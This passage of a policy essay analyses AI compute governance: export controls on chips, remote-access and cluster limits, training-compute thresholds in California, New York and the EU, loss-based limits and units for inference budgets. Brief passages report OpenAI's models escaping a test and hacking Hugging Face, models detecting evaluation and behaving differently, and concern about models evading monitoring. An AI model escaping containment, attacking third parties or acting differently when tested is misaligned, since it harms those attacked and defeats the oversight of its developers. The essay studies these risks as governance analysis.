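The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. This cap matters because buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. IFP argues that the ratings of individual chips have limited strategic relevance when chips can work together in similar networks, and that performance per dollar matters more. It estimates that, per dollar, the H200 offers 70% of the B300's performance for 8-bit training and about the same memory bandwidth.

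The rule still sets no limit on a chip's link speed or memory size, though applicants have to report both. Link speed can be the main constraint on how fast a large mixture-of-experts model runs, as DeepSeek's engineers calculated for V3.

The other gap is that the bandwidth limit affects only how officials review a licence application, while the 2023 thresholds for needing a licence depend on TPP and density. Suppose a company built a chip with a TPP of 1,599 and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It would take ten times as long as the H200 to read the 1,000-token prompt (0.6 seconds), but it could generate each token considerably faster (7.5 milliseconds). It would need no licence under the 2023 thresholds, so officials would have to stop it with an individual order, as they did with the H20.

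### Chips rented from abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China. In 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption considerably.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share workloads as a unified whole count together. Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days to get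 a licence if they want to continue.

At 15,832 TPP each, at most 757 H200s fit within the limit. Their combined peak speed at 16 bits is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. With 40% utilisation, a customer could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 386 days, or in half that time at 8 bits. The limit is also far stricter than one in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells, that rule would have required exporters to certify certain shipments to the bureau only above 253,000,000 TPP, or roughly 16,000 H200s. The government never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

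The new threshold uses TPP without a bandwidth limit. That would be reasonable if the only concern were training, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing the training *or running* of advanced models.

The H20 shows that chips with the same total TPP can have very different memory bandwidth. About 5,067 H20s add up to 12,000,000 TPP, as do about 757 H200s, but the H20s have 5.6 times the total memory bandwidth. Serving one user per chip, the H20s could generate almost 340,000 tokens per second, compared with about 60,000 for the H200s. The new limit may not apply to H20s, because it covers chips that meet the published TPP and density thresholds, which NVIDIA designed the H20 to avoid.

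The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The bureau bases this exemption on what the chips are used for, which can't be determined from their rated speed.

These limits may change soon. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how it adds up linked data centres to be key issues. The firm also mentions predictions that Congress will intensely scrutinize how the government handles the diversion of chips to China.

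### Limits on whole clusters

Some rules and proposals set a limit on the speed of an entire cluster instead. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre that had networking of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

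The networking condition separated machines that could train one model together from machines that only shared a building. Its threshold of 100 Gbit/s, or 12.5 GB/s, was low, at a quarter of the 50 GB/s per chip in DeepSeek's calculation for V3.

The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, but it didn't specify their precision or whether skipped zeros counted. The number of H200s needed to reach 10^20 therefore depends on the rating:

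| Rating | H200s needed |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 25,300 |

This fourfold range is unrelated to how fast the chips run in practice. The drafters could have avoided it by adopting the TPP conventions that the bureau published the same month.

Several proposals for international treaties also limit cluster speed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. Three of those four include a limit on processing speed or on the number of chips, by Miotti and colleagues, by Aguirre, and by Scher and colleagues. At 989 TFLOP/s per chip, the limits come to:

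| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Ban on total training compute above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP |
| Scher | 16 H100s | none | 10^24 FLOP |

A limit on speed supports a limit on the total because it sets the minimum time a violation would take. A cluster at Aguirre's upper limit would need at least 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach the banned total. At 40% utilisation it would need 289 days. Miotti's limit is ten times lower, so the minimum is more than three years.

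For this purpose, the gap between peak and real speed does little harm. Inspectors want to know the shortest time in which a government could break the agreement, and no software can make a cluster exceed its peak. An estimate based on the peak will probably be too short, which is safer than one that is too long. But the peak has to be for the fastest number format the violator could use. If a treaty measured speed at 16 bits but counted total compute regardless of precision, training at 8 bits could halve the 116 days.

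Finding the chips is probably a bigger problem than rating them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most facilities with about 10,000 H100s, as long as nobody tries to hide them. A cluster of 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Miotti's ban therefore starts at about the size inspectors can reliably see from above, while all three lower limits apply to clusters they could easily miss.

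### Why regulators use data-sheet figures

Testing each chip on real models, as an alternative to TPP, would capture memory traffic, launch overhead and everything else that a peak rating leaves out, but the result would depend on the software. FlashAttention made one attention step nearly six times as fast on an A100 without any change to the chip. Under a rule based on measured speed, a chip that was legal to export one month might need a licence the next because someone published a faster kernel.

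Because measured speed depends on software, a maker could also submit a chip with poor software, pass the test, and let customers write better kernels after the sale. Regulators would also have to choose the models, batch sizes and context lengths, and those choices can change which of two chips is faster. The H20 generates text faster than the H100 for one user, but is far slower with a batch of 206 short texts.

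Peak ratings avoid these problems. An exporter can calculate TPP from a data sheet before selling a chip, and anyone else can check the calculation. Chip makers already publish such figures for the older controls. Intel lists the APP of its processors, and AMD (2026) released a similar list for its server processors in April.

Data sheets can be wrong or out of date, so the January 2026 rule adds a physical check. An independent laboratory in the United States with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the specifications of each shipment, using a sample of chips that it selects itself. It checks TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory size, all of which are properties of the hardware.

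Memory bandwidth has the same practical advantages as TPP, which is a strong argument for adding it to the thresholds that still lack it. For the remote-access rule, the bureau could set a second limit on the combined bandwidth of the rented chips. A limit equal to the bandwidth of 757 H200s, at 4.8 TB/s each, would be about 3,600 TB/s. If the rule also covered H20s, a data centre could then provide only about 900 of them instead of 5,067. The drawback is that some chips with fast memory but little arithmetic power would need a licence even if the customer wanted them for scientific programs unrelated to AI.

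## Whether the gap weakens training-compute thresholds

Export controls restrict chips by their speed, so a gap between rated and real speed can undermine them. A critic could make a similar argument against thresholds on training compute:

1. Operation counts do not track how fast models run.
2. A threshold is sound only if its measure tracks whatever the rule targets.
3. Therefore, thresholds on training FLOP are unsound.

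The first premise is mostly true, although operation counts predict running time much better in training than in decode. The second seems reasonable. But the conclusion also requires that these thresholds target speed, which they don't. Legislators use them to identify models that are likely to be highly capable, and developers that can afford to build such models.

Suppose a developer trains one copy of the 30-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and another on 56 trillion. Training takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for the first copy and about 10^25 for the second. Both run at the same speed on the same chip because they have the same architecture, so a latency test can't tell them apart. The second is probably much more capable, and a threshold on training compute can separate it from the first.

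The critic could repair the argument by changing the first premise to "operation counts do not track capability". The conclusion would then follow, but memory traffic, launch overhead and slow sparse kernels would no longer be evidence for the premise. The critic would instead need evidence about capability, and there is now quite a lot.

### What the laws select for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) has both aims. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page quotes its definitions. A "frontier model", meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million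 in the previous year. This definition is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers.

The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It also includes integer operations, so it would cover the additions in a one-bit model. The European Commission's annex leaves that case unclear.

The National Law Review reports that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before passing the bill, legislators raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes,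 so changing the compute threshold would require a new law.

New York and Illinois have also enacted oversight laws for frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that SB 53 inspired both states. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, if that training cost more than $5 million. Without such a clause, a developer could copy much of a large model's ability into a small one that stays below the threshold.

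The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A provider can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so the operation count alone doesn't have to determine how a model is classified.

When it reviews SB 53's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does fairly well on the first two and less well on the third, since estimates from chip-hours can be wrong by a factor of two. Latency would do badly on all three, because nobody can measure it before the model exists and it changes with the chip, the batch size and the software.

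### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for compute thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can quantify it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommend using it as an initial filter that triggers notification and closer examination, such as tests of the model. The test results should then help determine which safeguards the model needs. They don't claim that training compute measures risk accurately.

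Sara Hooker argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so regulators who rely on a fixed number overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds, as governments had implemented them, would probably fail to reduce risk. She recommended, among other things, thresholds that adjust as the field changes and measures that combine compute with other indicators.

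Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, but they differ on how much the imperfection matters, which depends mainly on the kind of error. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas the regulator may never examine a dangerous model that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore still holds if a fair number of harmless models are above the threshold, but it is much weaker if many dangerous ones fall below.

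Critics of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, argued that a threshold nobody could update might capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The legislature acknowledged a similar problem in the opening findings of SB 53, where it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risks (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

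### Better algorithms

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that error falls smoothly as training compute increases, but only for a given way of training. Better methods shift the whole curve, so the same compute produces a better model.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the central estimate still held, compute requirements would halve 4.5 times in three years, and a model as good as one that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would now take about 4.4 × 10^23. At the ends of the range, the reduction would be about 6-fold or 150-fold. Even a 6-fold reduction is larger than the factor of two by which the two standard methods of estimating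 training compute usually differ.

A fixed threshold can therefore fail in two ways at once. It starts to miss models as capable as those it was written to catch, and it covers more models as developers' budgets grow. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the second effect "scope creep" and gives it as the reason for California's annual review.

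How a threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If the aim is to catch only the leading models of the day, the threshold should follow the compute those models use, which has mostly risen. Several current disagreements about the right number are probably about which of these purposes a threshold should serve.

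### Post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with other methods, including reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI's o1 scored 142.5 with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored only 137, although its loss was lower than o3's.

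This is strong evidence against judging a model by its pretraining alone, but weaker evidence against a compute threshold that includes reinforcement learning, as California's does. Such a threshold can still miss the gain if reinforcement learning improves the model a lot while adding little compute. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning adds a tenth to that. The total is 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold no matter how much the model has improved.

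### Running longer instead of training more

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation on each one, either to write a long chain of reasoning first or to make many attempts and keep the best. Neither method adds to the training compute unless the developer trains on the results. This is the only way latency matters much for training thresholds, because fast, cheap inference makes the extra computation practical.

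Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for one user. This takes at least 263 seconds on an H200, which must read the 16-bit parameters and the growing cache at each step. Storing the parameters at 4 bits cuts the minimum to 75 seconds without changing the model's training compute. In the original 263 seconds, the 4-bit version could write about 54,000 tokens.

Repeated attempts benefit even more, because decode leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. One answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 12.5 seconds. Sixty-four separate attempts at the same question, in one batch, take at least 14.5 seconds, since the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

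1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%.

The operation count rises 64-fold, but the time rises by only 16%. Making many attempts works best when the user can check answers automatically, such as by running tests on a program, because otherwise the user may not know which attempt to keep. A model also tends to repeat its mistakes, so the attempts won't be fully independent and 96% is an upper estimate for this example.

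If two models have the same training, the slower one would do less in the same amount of time. Two models on the same side of a training threshold can therefore differ in what they can do within an hour, partly because of memory bandwidth, kernels and batch size. Even when regulators measure training compute correctly, it leaves out part of what produces capability, and a limit on inference would need its own measure.

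### How well the count tracks spending

The other purpose of these thresholds is to find developers with a lot of money. Here the gap between count and time has a direct effect, because developers pay for chip-hours whether or not the chips are doing arithmetic. With H100s at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and dense training at 16 bits, the usual range of utilisation gives these costs:

| Training compute | Cost at 60% utilisation | Cost at 20% utilisation |
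|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $9 million | $28 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $94 million | $281 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $940 million | $2.8 billion |

The threefold range is small compared with the tenfold steps between the rows. Training at 8 bits could halve the costs again. An operation count can therefore distinguish a $10 million project from a $1 billion one. But it covers only the training included under the rule, not salaries, failed experiments or the cost of serving the model.

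A rule that combines operations with dollars is more sensitive to utilisation. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million H100-hours, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP at 56% utilisation. A developer who trained a model with just over 10^26 operations at 60% utilisation would have stayed below the dollar limit, while a competitor who trained the same model on the same data at less than 56% would have been covered.

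The result would also have depended on cloud rental prices. For fine-tuned models, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* sets a separate cost limit of $10 million. Developers would have calculated the cost using the average market price of cloud computing when fine-tuning began. If that price fell by half, a developer could do twice as much fine-tuning before reaching the limit.

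### The dispute over 10^26 and 10^25

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier and some took considerably less compute than that. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

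This is evidence of the more serious kind of error, in which a capable model falls below the threshold. It also comes from someone with access to the real totals, which companies usually keep secret. McCandlish was second author on the 2020 study that related compute to performance. He still calls compute an important foundation of AI research, but wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much they accelerate research.

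His statement covers most models, but not all. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models could still exceed 10^26 FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier speculated from Anthropic's total supply of computing power that one of them, Mythos, took around 10^27 FLOP. If both are right, California's threshold covers Anthropic's largest models and misses most of the others. According to the forum discussion, McCandlish's figure already includes reinforcement learning, so counting it wouldn't bring those other models above the threshold.

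When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for models from large AI developers. McCandlish says the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. That makes a purely self-interested motive less likely, although a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one.

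David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made that objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the lower threshold would impose costs that smaller firms and independent developers could absorb less easily than established laboratories could. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

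Whether Sacks is right depends on the law's other criteria for coverage. If it applied only to companies with revenues above $500 million, as California's heaviest duties do, a small firm could exceed 10^25 FLOP and still be exempt. Without a revenue test, his objection is much stronger, because reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost between $9 million and $28 million at the prices assumed above. A well-funded start-up could afford that, though most independent developers could not.

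Independent developers more often fine-tune a model someone else trained. SB 53 counts the original training towards the model's total, so a modified model could cross the threshold after very little extra training. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. A federal law with the same definition would exclude most of these developers.

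The factor of a hundred also has limited relevance, because it compares the proposal with the very largest models, while McCandlish's statement is about capable models that use much less compute. A threshold of 10^25 is too low if the law is meant to cover only the largest projects, and 10^26 is too high if it is meant to cover models about as capable as this year's typical Claude.

### Would a lower threshold have covered the Hugging Face incident?

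In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish argued that relying on the compute threshold alone had left this incident outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

These may be two different thresholds. SB 53 limits both which models it covers and which incidents developers have to report. Lowering the compute figure would bring in more models without changing what counts as a reportable incident. The case therefore supports McCandlish's proposal only if the model's training compute was the reason the law didn't apply.

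OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the state released recommendations from its own review (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Standards that applied to every company would make the compute threshold less important, because a model just below it would also be subject to obligations.

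The Department of Technology's review of the definitions is separate, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

### The European threshold

The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations, and the main complaint about it is that it is out of date. Bertuzzi reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

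LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal European Commission note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which is unfortunate because the Commission would use them to designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

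Raising the figure would leave the Commission with fewer models to supervise. But if what McCandlish describes is typical of efficient developers, a European threshold of 10^26 would exclude most of this year's Claude models.

### Testing capability directly

Regulators care about capability, so the obvious alternative to a compute threshold is to test for it. A test can catch a small model with dangerous skills and clear a large one without them. The gap between operation counts and running time doesn't affect the result unless the test has a time limit.

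The main difficulty is that developers can run a full test only once the model exists, when they may already be using it internally. Testing every model would also be expensive, so Heim and Koessler want a cheap filter first. And a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. The 30-billion-parameter model might solve a task in 5% of single attempts but at least once in most batches of 64, so the regulator would have to specify how much computation the model may use during the test.

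Many benchmarks have also become obsolete, Lorica notes, while pretraining loss has remained informative. Models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he expects this awareness to increase further.

### Revenue and other measures of size

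A revenue test is easy to apply and clearly not a technical measure. It also protects small firms, which was Sacks's concern. But it measures a company's sales, not its models. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would be exempt from the duties for large developers. A large retailer that trained one modest model would exceed the revenue threshold, and only the compute test would exempt it.

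Regulators could add other measures of size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative posted by the California Attorney General, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than $500 million a year in AI research spending. It also lists AI revenue, staff numbers and 10^26 operations, and adds a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems. The measures of capital and research spending would cover a laboratory without sales. However, valuations can change by billions of dollars in a month, and companies have some freedom to decide what counts as AI research spending.

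### Limits on pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed using pretraining loss to compare models from different developers. It also proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, which developers would agree not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. One large advantage of loss over training compute is that loss improves when an algorithm makes training more efficient, even if the compute doesn't change.

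*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Models would cross that range in about eleven months at the earlier rate and in less than seven weeks at the recent one. The trend alone doesn't show how much of the change came from algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

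Comparing different companies' models by loss takes some care because developers usually report loss per token, and Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. A rule against losses below 0.60 would stop the second model and allow the first. Regulators could avoid this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts.

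Manipulation is harder to prevent, because a developer that wants to stay within the limit needs a worse score, which is easier to get than a better one. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, though they might miss a subtle change to the training data or objective.

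Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技 explains that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks can teach a model to behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Alongside loss, he would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

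Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, as part of a wider set of limits. They warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. A company that broke the agreement, or any company once the limit ended, could then use all of those discoveries at once and catch up quickly. A cap on training compute has the same problem. Algorithmic progress also weakens a compute cap while everyone complies, because developers can immediately use each new method to train a better model with the same number of operations.

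## Choosing a unit for inference and research budgets

A training threshold applies to a single total for each model. Rules can also cover a company's ongoing computing, such as answering users, running experiments and checking what its models produce. These rules need a unit for adding up very different kinds of work, and the choice of unit largely determines which work they limit. For example, a month of text generation can take many chip-hours but relatively few FLOP.

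### Inference without a threshold

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice for frontier AI. All three use training compute to trigger duties, and none attaches a duty to inference. Developers can therefore stay below a threshold by using extra inference to make up for less training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability might need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 with heavy computation at inference.

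Ansari then lists 20 ways to govern inference directly, in three groups: monitoring what a provider uses compute for, verifying its claims, and enforcing limits. One of the verification methods is to read a model's written reasoning for signs of what it is doing. Ansari rates each method on a four-point scale:

- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
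- Near-term: the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up.
- Requires R&D: key components are missing, and the work would take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the method exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the 20 methods rely on technology that is already in commercial use. The ratings measure whether the technology exists, not whether it would give a regulator reliable evidence. According to Ansari, the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates, and no method is adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

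Cloud companies could keep the records, since they serve models as well as rent out training clusters. But inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, and a log of those reveals much more about users than a record of a training customer booking many chips for a long time. A regulator could avoid most of that intrusion by asking only for monthly totals, but would have to specify what to add up.

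### Five units

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | What it misses | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Arithmetic | Developers, from model sizes and token counts | Memory traffic, launch overhead, waiting | Fewer operations, even if they take longer |
| Chip-hours | Time that chips are in use | Cloud companies, from billing records | Differences between chips | Faster software and larger batches |
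| Energy | Electricity | Site operators and power companies, from meters | The purpose of the work | Efficient chips and cooling |
| Tokens | Text read and written | Companies that serve models | Model size, and the cost of writing compared with reading | Larger models and shorter answers |
| Money | Spending | Financial auditors | Price changes and discounts | Cheap chips and long contracts |

FLOP and chip-hours differ most for decode, where a chip spends most of its time reading memory. Suppose a laboratory gives a research team a monthly budget of 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for 10,000 H200-hours of training at 40% utilisation. If the team runs the 30-billion-parameter model at the speeds the roofline bound allows, the same budget lasts for:

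| Work | Utilisation | H200-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 10,000 |
| Decode, 64 short texts at once | 31% | 13,000 |
| Decode, eight texts of 32,000 tokens | 3% | 133,000 |
| Decode, one short text | 0.5% | 820,000 |

With this budget, the team could keep 14 chips busy all month training, or more than 1,100 chips generating text for one user each. The budget still limits short-text output to about 240 billion tokens, but a team that generates one text at a time would almost certainly run out of chips before it ran out of FLOP.

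A team with a budget of 10,000 chip-hours pays the same for each hour even when the arithmetic units sit idle while the chip reads memory, so it has a good reason to use them better. If it stores the parameters at 16 bits and decodes one short text at a time, it can generate at most 2.9 billion tokens. Storing the parameters at 4 bits would raise that limit to about 11.5 billion, and processing 64 short texts at once at 16 bits would raise it to 184 billion. Neither change affects the FLOP per token.

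Chip-hour and FLOP budgets can lead to opposite choices. FlashAttention and speculative decoding both save time by performing extra operations, so they use fewer chip-hours but use up more of a FLOP budget that counts every operation the chips perform.

The drawback of setting a budget in chip-hours is that better software loosens the limit. If a laboratory's kernels become twice as fast, the same number of chip-hours covers twice as much research. A regulator who wanted to hold the amount of research constant would have to keep lowering the limit.

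Chip-hours are much easier to check than FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud billing records as usable now, although they don't cover chips that developers own. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. Counting FLOP on the chip still requires research and development. H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but these were designed for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that developing proper meters would take 18 months to four years, and that getting them into enough chips would take another four years.

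### Energy, tokens and money

Every large site already has electricity meters, and the same paper rates them as usable now for rough detection. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 3,600 kWh a day. But a meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would cause false alarms.

Energy counts decode more fully than FLOP does, but less fully than chip-hours do. A chip uses electricity to move data during decode, but its arithmetic units draw less when idle than when busy. If an H200 drew 700 watts in training and 400 in decode, an energy budget that allowed 10,000 hours of training would allow 17,500 hours of decode. An energy budget also allows more computing for companies with newer chips or cooler sites, which a regulator may not intend.

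Tokens are the most natural unit for a company that sells text, and its servers already count them, but they are a poor measure of computing. A model can take about 200 times as long to write a long text for one user as to read it. A model ten times as large would use about ten times as many operations for the same number of tokens, so a token budget favours large models. It also favours models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text, whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Companies that split text into shorter pieces would use up their budget sooner on the same passages.

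One advantage of a token budget over chip-hours is that faster chips and software don't loosen it. But it would probably become very restrictive. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

Spending can measure every kind of computing, and companies already record it in their accounts. But prices vary, so a $1 million budget buys 500,000 chip-hours at $2 each and only 250,000 at $4. Spending figures can also include more than chips. You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which covers both compute and infrastructure. Nobody can convert that into chip-hours without knowing how much went to each.

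Industry benchmarks often combine these units. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* gives results in tokens per second per GPU and in dollars per million tokens. If an H200 costs $2 an hour, generating a million tokens with the 30-billion-parameter model costs at least $6.94 with one user, or at least $0.11 with 64 users and short texts.

### Logging chip-hours by purpose

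*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how they use their compute and let independent auditors verify the reports. A company could then show, for example, how much of its compute goes to AI research. Lifland sees verified reporting as a first step towards deliberately slowing AI development.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the accounting could work. Each company would keep a database of all its workloads, recording the GPU-hours, type of GPU, time and user for each one. Entries for inference would also include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

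The company would then convert all the hours into a common unit and sort the workloads by purpose. "Capabilities" work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and any internal inference that supports these. If a project improves both capabilities and safety, its hours count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are hard to classify.

The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, they are:

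| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, output used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

"Idle" covers chips that are switched off, broken, held as spares or not yet in service, but not unused arithmetic units in a running chip.

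The log also has to record the chips a developer uses instead of the chips it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes the same distinction when estimating how much compute the largest developers use, because some of them rent most of their chips from other companies.

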